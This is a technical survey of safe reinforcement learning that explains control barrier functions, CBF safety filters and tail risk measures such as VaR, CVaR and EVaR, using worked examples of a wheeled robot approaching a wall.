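# Risk Signals and Control Barrier Functions in Safe Reinforcement Learning

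## Reinforcement learning, safe sets and control barrier functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program should stay within during training, afterwards, or both. One tool for this is the control barrier function (CBF), which comes from control engineering. A CBF measures how far a machine is from danger, and an inequality attached to it limits how fast that distance may shrink. Another tool is a risk signal, a number computed at each step that estimates how likely a failure is or how severe it would be. Researchers combine the two in several ways and disagree about which is best.

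A wheeled robot must drive up to a wall as fast as it can without touching it. Its designer could combine both goals in one score that subtracts one point for each second of the trip and P points for contact. If braking late saves two seconds per trip but ends in contact once in a hundred trips, it gains 2 points and loses P/100 points on average, so a program that maximises the score will brake late whenever P is below 200. With P = 100, the robot learns to hit the wall occasionally because the time saved outweighs the penalty. If P is huge, the program may learn to stay where it is, because most fast approaches early in training end in contact. The right P depends on how much time late braking saves and how often it fails, which the designer does not know before training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) argues for explicit constraints partly because the usual solution, searching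 over penalty coefficients, is slow and takes a lot of computation.

### States, actions and critics

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes a state (for the robot, the gap to the wall), chooses an action (a speed), and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

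The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards r₀ + ρr₁ + ρ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Most papers write the discount factor as γ, but this report uses γ only for the barrier's decay rate, as barrier papers do.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In practice, a neural network called the critic estimates one of these functions from experience. A second network, the actor, represents the policy and is trained to favor actions with high estimated values. A critic trained on safety costs instead of rewards is called a safety critic, and it predicts how much safety cost an action will lead to.

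An agent cannot learn which actions are good without trying some that turn out badly. In their survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) attribute the need for safety measures to this exploration and to the gap between the real machine and the simulators where most training happens. They group safety methods by how strictly they enforce constraints. Soft constraints shape the policy so that it eventually behaves well, but do not correct individual actions during training. Hard constraints change an unsafe action before the machine carries it out. Probabilistic constraints fall between the two and limit the probability of a violation.

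### A budget on the average

The most common soft constraint is a budget. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a second signal, a safety cost c, and bounds its expected total:

maximise E[Σ ρᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ ρᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, t counts steps, and d is the budget. For the robot, c could be 1 at every step in contact with the wall and 0 otherwise. The designer no longer has to guess how many seconds a collision is worth. Many algorithms find that trade-off automatically. They subtract λ times the excess cost from the return, and raise λ when the average cost exceeds the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead proposed policy updates that in theory improve the return while respecting the constraint. The practical algorithm, CPO, approximates those updates. It trained neural network policies with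 thousands of parameters and approximately satisfied the constraints.

A limit on expected cost does not rule out rare episodes with very high cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. The multiplier cannot correct this because it responds only to the mean. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives a general version, in which a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs and cost L in the rest meets the budget d whenever 0.05L ≤ d. With d = 25, L can be as large as 500. *SteinGate* (2026) starts from the same problem, that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe in the average.

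Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common benchmark, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, in eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost over all episodes also exceeded the budget. The exception was CPO on the task PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19 against the budget of 25, while its worst tenth averaged 139. That policy also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms. The experiment clearly shows large tails, but most of them belong to policies that an ordinary report of mean cost would have flagged.

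*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter budget, under which the total cost must stay below the threshold with probability 1. A chance constraint instead requires the state to remain safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost bound imply a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. For example, a robot might incur one unit of cost for each step in contact with the wall, without discounting. If the expected total is at most 0.01, the chance of any contact is also at most 0.01, because every run with contact costs at least one unit. But a 1% chance of contact does not guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.01. If the robot touches the wall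 in one run out of a hundred and stays against it for 100 steps in that run, the expected cost is 1, a hundred times higher.

All of these constraints apply to whole runs, so a robot one metre from the wall cannot use them to determine whether 3 m/s is too fast at that moment.

### The safe set and the barrier inequality

Barrier methods define safety in terms of the system's state, x. They use a function h that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it, so the safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. For the robot, h can be the gap in metres. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as the forward invariance of the safe set. Some papers use the opposite sign. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha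 and Biron, 2025) counts h ≤ 0 as safe, which reverses every inequality below.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a condition for invariance in systems without control inputs. The condition is that h must not be falling wherever h = 0, so it constrains the system only at the boundary. A controller built on it alone can let the robot drive at full speed toward the wall and then has to stop it abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) observe in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such control laws are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary. Some earlier barrier methods instead required that h never fall anywhere. That would keep this robot safe but make it useless, because it could never get closer to the wall than where it started.

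The CBF inequality lets h fall, at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbol u is the action, which control engineers call the input, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time under that action. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Far from the wall, α(h) is large and the gap may close quickly. Close to the wall, the permitted rate shrinks, and at h = 0 the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system outside the set, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so a controller that obeys the inequality must increase h, which steers the system back.

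For a large class of machines the motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift, meaning how the state moves when the input is zero, and g describes how the input pushes it. The chain rule then splits ḣ into two parts:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

L_f h is the rate of change of h due to the drift, and L_g h is the change in that rate per unit of input. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state at least one allowed u satisfies this inequality. The robot's input is its approach speed v, and it has no drift. The gap therefore shrinks at speed v, and the inequality becomes −v ≥ −α(gap), or v ≤ α(gap). With α(h) = 2h per second, the speed limit is 2 m/s at a gap of one metre and 0.2 m/s at ten centimetres. If the robot starts one metre away and always drives at the limit, the gap after t seconds is e^(−2t) metres, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

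Ames, Coogan and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem. If h is a CBF and its slope does not vanish on the boundary, any controller that obeys the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps C forward invariant. They also give a converse. If C is closed and bounded, the same slope condition holds, and some controller can keep the system inside C, then h satisfies the inequality on C for some α. In that sense the condition is no stricter than necessary, although the α a designer picks may well be stricter than the machine needs. The theorem assumes that h is a CBF. A real robot has limited brakes and cannot change speed at once, so the gap alone may not be a CBF, in which case the theorem does not guarantee safety.

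### The discrete form and the nearest safe action

A learning agent acts in steps, so the papers on reinforcement learning mostly use a version without derivatives:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The decay rate γ is the fraction of the remaining distance that the system may use up in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that a smaller γ makes h decay more slowly and keeps the state further from the boundary. Safety is proved by applying the inequality k times. *Toward Safety-Aware Informative Motion Planning for Legged Robots* (2021) states the result, which is that h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. This lower bound is never negative if the system starts in a safe state.

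The barrier margin is the difference between the two sides of the inequality, H = h(next) − (1 − γ) h(now). An action strictly satisfies the inequality if H is positive and violates it if H is negative. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) computes H for a two-legged robot from a simplified model of its steps and uses it to build a safety function for training. The full robot differs from the simplified model, so the paper's evidence that it is safe comes from experiments rather than from the inequality.

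The inequality sorts actions into permitted and forbidden. It does not choose among the permitted ones. A safety filter does that: it takes whatever action the agent proposes and returns the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. In symbols, the filter finds the u that

minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the barrier inequality

When the inequality is linear in u, as it is for the class of machines above, this problem is a quadratic program, usually called a CBF-QP, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. In the discrete version, the constraint is linear only if h(next) is linear in the action, which is true for the robot at the wall but not in general.

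With one constraint and no limits on the input, the program has a one-line solution, which keeps the proposed input if it is permitted and otherwise moves it just far enough to make the inequality an equality. More constraints make the solution harder to find. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out that training runs many simulated copies of a robot in parallel, so calling a solver at every step of every copy becomes prohibitively slow. They derive an explicit solution for any number of constraints by dividing the state space into regions according to which constraints bind. The number of possible regions grows combinatorially with the number of constraints, so their method keeps using one region's formula until a test shows that the state has left it, and calls the solver only then.

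Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall, a step lasts 0.1 s, and γ = 0.2. The next gap must be at least 0.8 × 1 m = 0.8 m. At speed v the robot covers 0.1v metres in a step, so 1 − 0.1v ≥ 0.8 and the speed limit is 2 m/s. If the agent proposes 3 m/s, the next gap would be 0.7 m and the margin H would be −0.1 m, which violates the condition. The filter therefore returns 2 m/s, where H is zero. If the agent proposes 1.5 m/s, the next gap would be 0.85 m and H would be 0.05 m, so the filter leaves the speed unchanged. If the robot moves at the limit each step, the limit falls to 1.6 m/s after one step, when the gap is 0.8 m, and to 1.28 m/s after two.

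γ determines how quickly the agent may approach the boundary of the safe set. The table assumes that the agent always approaches as fast as this limit allows, starting from 1 m.

| Decay rate γ | Speed limit at 1 m | Gap after 1 s | Time until the gap is under 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 9.0 s |
| 0.2 | 2 m/s | 0.11 m | 2.1 s |
| 0.5 | 5 m/s | 0.001 m | 0.7 s |
| 1 | 10 m/s | 0 | 0.1 s |

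When γ = 1, the inequality requires only that the next gap not be negative, so the robot may reach the wall in a single step. Because h = 0 is in the safe set, a designer who wants to prevent contact would define h as the gap minus some clearance.

Ames, Xu and colleagues tested their quadratic program on adaptive cruise control, where a driver sets a speed and the car must still keep a safe distance from a slower car ahead. They wrote the distance as a hard constraint and the desired speed as a soft one, which the program may relax. When the two conflict, the car drives below the desired speed to keep a safe distance.

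### What the filter leaves out

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot's position after the next step can be predicted exactly. Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s on a dry floor and then on a wet one. The predicted gap after the next step is 0.8 m on both floors. On the dry floor the true gap is almost exactly that, but on the wet floor the wheels sometimes slip and the true gap varies around 0.8 m. The filter still returns 2 m/s on both floors, because the inequality uses a single value of h(next) and does not account for its spread.

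Lowering γ does not fix this. It also slows the robot on the dry floor, and it stops helping near the wall, because at a gap of one centimetre, a slip of two centimetres means contact whatever γ is. The filter also does not account for severity, since a brush at walking pace and a crash at full speed both count as h < 0.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, consider a robot that moves among obstacles whose next positions it can only predict with noise. The next value of h is then a random variable, so a plain inequality on it can't be judged true or false in advance. The designer has to choose what to require of the whole distribution, and any choice introduces a risk signal. For example, the inequality could be required to hold on average, with a given probability, or for the average of the worst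 few per cent of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

A risk signal can enter in four places. Wang and colleagues put it inside the barrier constraint, where the tail average of h(next) replaces h(next) and the filter is otherwise unchanged. Others put it in the reward or the critics, so that it shapes what the agent learns without correcting individual actions. For example, Hou and colleagues' BCPPO trains five critics to predict cost and penalises actions on which they disagree, though they say the penalty is neither the probability of a disaster nor a safety guarantee. A learned estimate of risk can also serve as the barrier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) provides part of the basis for this by showing how a limit on expected future cost can define a set of states inside the safe set. Finally, the degree of caution can change from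 step to step. Wang and colleagues do this as well, with a rule that starts with almost no tolerance for risk and raises it, up to a fixed cap, until at least one action is permitted.

Supporters of these placements disagree on whether combining a barrier with a risk signal makes training steadier or more erratic. They also disagree on how much the robot slows down beyond what the stated risk requires, and on what a safety guarantee still covers when learned networks represent h, the robot's motion, or the spread of the next gap.

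## What a risk signal measures

On a wet floor the robot's next gap is uncertain, and a designer who wants one number for the danger must choose an uncertain quantity and a risk measure. The quantity could be the barrier margin H after the next step, the total safety cost over the rest of the run, or whether the run ends in failure. The risk measure is the rule that turns the quantity's possible values and their probabilities into a single number. Papers often call the result "risk" without separating the two choices, and the results can differ greatly. For example, at a gap of one metre with γ = 0.2, a margin of −20 cm means the robot has violated the barrier inequality but is still 60 cm from the wall.

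### The probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start from the event of failure. They mark some states as error states, where the run ends, and define the risk of a state x under a policy π as

R^π(x) = P(the run reaches an error state | it starts at x and follows π)

A risk signal's value depends on both the state and the policy. For example, a robot one metre from a wall has a lower risk if its policy brakes early than if it brakes late.

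Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning measured the variance of the return or its worst values. Geibel and Wysotzki argue that neither is necessarily closely related to danger. In their experiments, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible. They also object to handling failure through a large negative reward. If the return is the yield of a chemical plant that may explode, an operator who adds a penalty for explosions still does not know how likely an explosion is. Their method lets the user set a limit on the probability of failure and maximises the return within that limit.

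This risk can be learned like a value function. Suppose a run incurs a cost of 1 if it ends in an error state and no cost otherwise. Its total cost is then either 1 or 0, and the expected total is the probability of failure. With u for the action and x′ for the next state, this gives the recursive equation

R^π(x, u) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) [c(x, u, x′) + R^π(x′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states, and c is 1 on the transition that closes a run in an error state and 0 on every other transition. Say that a robot close to the wall has, at each step, a 1% chance of contact, a 90% chance of stopping safely and a 9% chance of still rolling in the same place. Then R = 0.01 + 0.09R, so R is about 1.1%. An agent can estimate the same number from experience without knowing the transition probabilities, using a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values. A safety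 critic trained on this cost estimates the same probability.

The equation has no discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain collision 20 steps ahead would add only 0.12 to the risk, and the result would no longer be a probability.

Every error state counts as 1, so a light touch and a crash get the same value. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make the same criticism of chance constraints, which suit yes-or-no events such as collisions but do not change when the costs beyond the threshold grow. Expected cost includes severity, but limiting it does not limit the tail of the cost distribution. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, for instance, have human experts design a signal that is large when a car enters an unsafe state, and they bound its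 expected sum.

### Quantiles and tail averages

Tail measures describe only the bad end of a distribution. Finance papers mostly define them for losses, where large values are bad. For the barrier margin, small values are bad, so the signs in the formulas are reversed. With β as the share of worst outcomes, the value-at-risk (VaR) of H is a quantile:

VaR_β(H) = the largest ζ for which P(H ≥ ζ) ≥ 1 − β

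If VaR at β = 0.05 is 3 cm, the margin is at least 3 cm in 95% of cases. The remaining 5% could be anything. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages over them:

CVaR_β(H) = (1/β) ∫₀^β VaR_s(H) ds

When H has a continuous distribution, this equals E[H | H ≤ VaR_β(H)], the form that Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, apply to the barrier margin. The shorter form can go wrong when single values carry a lot of probability, as Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out. They also give a version that is easier to optimise. For H it reads

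CVaR_β(H) = max over ζ of { ζ − E[max(ζ − H, 0)] / β }

A program can maximise over ζ and the action together, using ordinary expectations, without first finding the quantile.

CVaR_β(H) ≥ 0 implies P(H ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − β. CVaR is the average of the margin H over the worst fraction β of outcomes, and VaR is the upper edge of that fraction, so VaR is at least as large as CVaR. If CVaR is at least zero, VaR is too, and by the definition of VaR the margin is then at least zero with probability at least 1 − β.

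The converse is false. On each of two floors, the margin is 5 cm in 96% of cases and negative in the other 4%:

| | Margin in the bad 4% | P(H < 0) | VaR at β = 0.05 | CVaR at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor A | −1 cm | 4% | 5 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Floor B | −20 cm | 4% | 5 cm | −15 cm |

The worst 5% consists of the bad 4% and another 1% at 5 cm, so the average on floor A is (0.04 × (−1) + 0.01 × 5)/0.05 = 0.2 cm. Both floors satisfy a chance constraint at 5% and have the same VaR, but only floor A satisfies the CVaR condition.

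Conventions differ between papers, so they need checking before any comparison. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives the upper-tail and lower-tail versions of these measures side by side. Samuelson and Yang's level is the share of outcomes left out of the average, so their 0.95 is a β of 0.05. Signs need checking too. In *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, Liao and Yang (2026) derive the right condition for a Gaussian margin X, but in one line they equate it with CVaR(−X) ≥ 0, which under their own definition would require X to be well below zero.

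### Entropic measures and the worst distribution

Entropic risk, also known as exponential risk, is older in control theory than CVaR and has no sharp cut-off between the tail and the rest:

Ent_θ(H) = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θH)], with θ > 0

The exponential gives low margins much more weight than high ones. *RASR* (2022) lists these properties of the measure: it approaches the mean as θ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible value as θ grows, and it equals μ − θσ²/2 for a Gaussian H with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

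The variance in that expression makes θ depend on the units. With a mean margin of 3 cm, a standard deviation of 2 cm and θ = 10, the measure is 0.03 − 5 × 0.0004 = 0.028 in metres, which looks safe, but 3 − 5 × 4 = −17 in centimetres. A value of θ copied from another problem therefore means little by itself.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) takes a risk level β in place of θ:

EVaR_β(H) = the largest value over θ > 0 of { Ent_θ(H) + (ln β)/θ }

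Since ln β is negative, the second term lowers the value. The formula comes from the Chernoff inequality, which bounds a tail probability by the mean of an exponential: P(H ≤ ζ) ≤ e^(θζ) E[e^(−θH)] for every positive θ. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ζ gives the expression in braces, and maximizing over θ gives the tightest bound. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) gives the order of the risk measures for losses. For a margin, the order is EVaR ≤ CVaR ≤ VaR, so requiring EVaR ≥ 0 is at least as strict as requiring CVaR ≥ 0. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) defines EVaR directly for gains and gives its limits, which are the mean at β = 1 and the worst value as β approaches zero.

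EVaR also depends on outcomes outside the worst share. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) shows this with two losses that are identical in the tail but differ everywhere else, where one is smaller by an amount M. VaR and CVaR are the same for both losses however large M is, whereas EVaR is lower for the smaller loss. This clearly helps an investor, but it is less clear that it helps a barrier, because extra room on steps that were already safe does not make the unsafe steps safer. The paper also argues for EVaR on computational grounds. When the distribution is given as a list of samples, the usual linear program for CVaR grows with the number of samples, while the paper's EVaR problem keeps the same number of variables and constraints.

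The measures above require a known distribution, but worst-case CVaR requires only a set of distributions that contains the true one. *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023) defines worst-case CVaR as the least favourable CVaR over such a set, for example all distributions with a given mean and variance. *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2023) combines the measure with a Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy measurements.

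### How many standard deviations of margin

For a Gaussian margin, VaR, CVaR and EVaR all have the form μ − κσ, so requiring the measure to be at least zero keeps the mean margin μ at least κ standard deviations above zero. Worst-case CVaR over all distributions with the same mean and variance also has this form. The coefficient κ depends only on β and the measure. In the Gaussian case, entropic risk subtracts θσ²/2 from μ, so it has no fixed κ.

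At β = 0.05 the coefficients come out as follows.

For VaR, the lowest 5% of a standard normal variable lies below −1.645, so κ = 1.645.

For CVaR, κ is how many standard deviations below the mean that lowest 5% lies on average. If φ is the standard normal density, the integral of xφ(x) from −∞ to −1.645 is −φ(1.645) = −0.1031. Dividing by 0.05 gives an average of −2.063, so κ = 2.063.

For EVaR, we substitute the Gaussian formula for entropic risk and maximise μ − θσ²/2 + (ln β)/θ over θ > 0. The maximum is at θ = √(−2 ln β)/σ, which gives κ = √(−2 ln β), or about 2.448 when β = 0.05.

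The bound on worst-case CVaR follows from splitting the outcomes into the worst share β and the rest. If the worst share averages μ − d, the rest must average μ + dβ/(1 − β) to keep the overall mean at μ. The gap between these averages contributes βd²/(1 − β) to the variance, and this contribution cannot exceed the total variance σ². So d is at most κσ, where κ = √((1 − β)/β), and a distribution with two values reaches this limit. At β = 0.05, κ = √19 ≈ 4.359.

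The table applies these to a margin with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

| Measure | κ | Average margin needed | P(H < 0) at that margin, if H is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 1.645 | 3.3 cm | 5% |
| CVaR | 2.063 | 4.1 cm | 2.0% |
| EVaR | 2.448 | 4.9 cm | 0.7% |
| Worst-case CVaR | 4.359 | 8.7 cm | 0.0007% |

Liao and Yang report a per-step bound of 2% for their vehicle controller, which uses CVaR at a risk level of 0.05. Under Gaussian noise, a 5% CVaR constraint is in effect a 2% chance constraint.

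If the noise is not Gaussian, the smaller coefficients can be far too small. The Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality uses only the mean and variance. It shows that when the mean is κ standard deviations above zero, the probability of a negative margin is at most 1/(1 + κ²). For κ = 2.063 this bound is 19%, nearly four times the stated β. Lowering the bound to 5% requires κ = 4.359, the same coefficient as for worst-case CVaR. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang and colleagues prefer the Gaussian formula because such inequalities can be more conservative. They are right if the noise in each mode of their model is Gaussian. If nobody has checked the shape of the noise, guaranteeing the 5% limit requires a mean margin of 8.7 cm instead of 4.1 cm.

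### What coherence requires

CVaR is popular in large part because it is coherent, a property that Artzner and colleagues proposed for financial risk in 1999. Majumdar and Pavone explain coherence for robots by imagining a certification agency that requires a deposit large enough to cover the costs a robot may cause. The deposit is the risk measure, and coherence imposes four conditions on it.

- Monotonicity: a robot whose costs are higher in every situation needs at least as large a deposit.
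- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no larger a deposit than the two deposits added up.

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of a crash that costs 100. At β = 0.05, the VaR of each robot's cost is zero because the chance of a crash is below 5%. The chance that at least one robot crashes is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of their total cost is 100. CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

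Majumdar and Pavone's own example against VaR shows a different problem, which is the insensitivity to the tail already seen on floors A and B. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a level of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second is ranked as less risky. This would be a defect even if risks were never added together.

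Other familiar measures are not coherent either. The sum of mean and variance is not monotone. In Majumdar and Pavone's example with four equally likely disturbances, a controller with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores worse than one with losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4, though its losses are never higher. Entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, so it has the same problem with units. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) likewise classifies VaR, exponential utility and mean-variance as not coherent. CVaR and EVaR are both coherent. According to Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, CVaR is also the smallest coherent measure that is never below VaR, among those that depend only on the distribution of losses. A designer who wants both coherence and a probability guarantee at every level of noise therefore needs a measure at least as cautious as CVaR.

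Subadditivity may not matter for one barrier margin at one step, and Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it matters for low-level control in general. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot make the two movements separately, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate deposits would mean. A more practical reason to want subadditivity is that, together with positive homogeneity, it makes a risk measure convex. Wang and colleagues rely on the convexity of CVaR to get a constraint that a solver can handle quickly. For a safety filter, this is a stronger argument for coherence than diversification is.

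### Randomness and ignorance

A robot that has crossed the same wet floor ten thousand times knows how its wheels slip there but still cannot predict the next slip. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. A robot that has never been on a wet floor does not know the distribution of slips. This lack of knowledge, which practice reduces, is called epistemic uncertainty. A CVaR computed from a learned distribution accounts for aleatoric uncertainty, but it accounts for epistemic uncertainty only if the distribution has been widened to allow for it.

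An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different starting weights, often on different samples of the data. If each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next gap, the average of the variances estimates the randomness, and the spread of the means estimates the ignorance. The five critics in Hou and colleagues' BCPPO form an ensemble, and their disagreement is a signal of ignorance. Networks with the same design may agree even where none of them has data, so this signal can be low when ignorance is high.

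A Gaussian process starts from a prior assumption about how smoothly an unknown function varies, then narrows its prediction near each observation. If the average slip on a given floor has a prior standard deviation of 5 cm, and individual slips vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 cm, then after n slips at the same spot the variance of the estimated average is 25 × 4/(25n + 4) cm². The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore 1.9 cm after one slip and 0.6 cm after ten. More observations don't reduce the variation between individual slips, so after ten observations the predicted variance of the next slip is 4 + 0.4 cm². How well the model separates uncertainty about the average from variation between slips depends on how accurate the assumed smoothness and noise level are.

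A learned return distribution comes from a critic that predicts many quantiles of the total reward or cost instead of only the mean. With 20 equally spaced quantiles of cost, the average of the two highest approximates CVaR at β = 0.1. The quantiles describe randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices, but they do not by themselves show how much data supports them. A critic trained on only three examples of a situation may predict a narrow distribution in the wrong place. Some designs therefore train an ensemble of these critics.

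Coherent measures can belong to either kind, because the same number can describe caution about known noise or protection against a somewhat wrong model. This follows from a theorem, cited by Majumdar and Pavone, that every coherent measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/β times as likely as it originally was, which is 20 times at β = 0.05. For EVaR, it contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the original, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most −ln β.

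This protection does not cover outcomes to which the original model gives zero probability. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the cost of such outcomes does not affect EVaR at any risk level. It does not affect CVaR either, because multiplying a zero probability by twenty still gives zero. If the robot's model gives ice zero probability, no choice of β will make the risk measure account for ice. Worst-case CVaR does account for unforeseen outcomes, but only to the extent that the assumed mean and variance allow. Those two numbers may be wrong. Liao and Yang address part of this problem by using prediction errors to update an estimate of the noise covariance while the vehicle drives.

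### Risk as people perceive it

Suresh and Martínez (2021), in *Risk-perception-aware control design under dynamic spatial risks*, want a robot's safe set to match what the people around it consider safe. They take their measure from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of decisions in which people distort both costs and probabilities. With the possible costs sorted from lowest to highest, and Sᵢ as the probability of a cost of at least cᵢ, the perceived risk is

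Σ v(cᵢ) [w(Sᵢ) − w(Sᵢ₊₁)], with v(c) = λc^η and w(p) = e^(−b(−ln p)^a)

λ sets aversion to risk, and η, between 0 and 1, sets sensitivity to larger costs. The parameters a and b distort the probabilities, and the S after the last cost is zero. (In the paper, the bracket has the preceding S in place of the following one, which would make most of the weights negative.) With all four parameters at 1, the formula is the expected cost. With a = 0.7 and b = 1, a 1% chance of the worst cost has a weight of 5.4%, which fits people's tendency to overrate rare disasters.

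Suresh and Martínez define the safe set as the states where perceived risk stays within a tolerance, and they build control barrier functions from it. They prove that their model is more "inclusive" than CVaR or expected cost, meaning that its parameters produce a wider range of safe and risky sets. The proof shows less than "inclusive" suggests, because part of it uses only the multiplier λ, and doubling λ has the same effect as halving the tolerance on expected cost. Another part requires every cost to exceed 1, which depends on the units. The model's real addition is the way it distorts probabilities, which the paper tests in two-dimensional simulations. The paper leaves user studies out of scope, so it provides no evidence that people find the resulting motion safer.

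A barrier of this kind also protects only against perceived risk. With a = 2 and b = 1, a 1% chance of the worst cost has a weight of less than one in a billion, so the robot may satisfy its barrier while accepting that chance. Majumdar and Pavone suggest using human judgement more cautiously, by learning a risk measure from people's choices but keeping it within the well-behaved class.

### When today's plan looks wrong tomorrow

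A tail measure applied to the total cost of a run has a problem that the mean does not. For example, a robot will cross a floor tomorrow that has a 10% chance of being wet. Crossing costs nothing if the floor is dry. If it is wet, the robot can go slowly, which always costs 5, or fast, which costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. The designer uses CVaR with β = 0.1.

As assessed today, the worst 10% of cases are the wet ones, so CVaR is the average cost on a wet floor. That is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 for going fast and 5 for going slowly, so the plan with the lowest CVaR is to go fast if the floor is wet. If the floor is wet tomorrow, the worst 10% of the remaining cases are the crashes, and CVaR becomes 30 for going fast and stays at 5 for going slowly. The same measure at the same level now favors going slowly, even though the plan already accounted for a wet floor.

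This is called time inconsistency. Majumdar and Pavone describe the reverse case, in which a plan fails the risk limit today even though it would pass in every state the robot could reach tomorrow. Samuelson and Yang trace the problem to the fact that CVaR does not obey the tower rule, by which the average of tomorrow's averages is today's average. Dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working back from the last step, therefore does not apply directly, and most reinforcement learning relies on the same recursion.

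Samuelson and Yang distinguish two remedies. The robot can commit to today's plan and refuse to revise it, which in the example means driving fast on a wet floor when its own measure advises against it. Or the designer can apply the measure step by step, taking the risk of tomorrow's risk. Majumdar and Pavone favour this second remedy and write it as a nested formula:

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …))

where Zₖ is the cost at step k and ρₖ is the measure applied at that step. (The ρ here is a risk measure and has nothing to do with discounting.) In the example, the nested value is 30 for going fast and 5 for going slowly on both days, so the plan stands. The price is that the number becomes hard to read, as Majumdar and Pavone admit. Two nested 10% tails have singled out the worst 1% of cases here, and over many steps the caution can compound well beyond the β that the designer wrote down.

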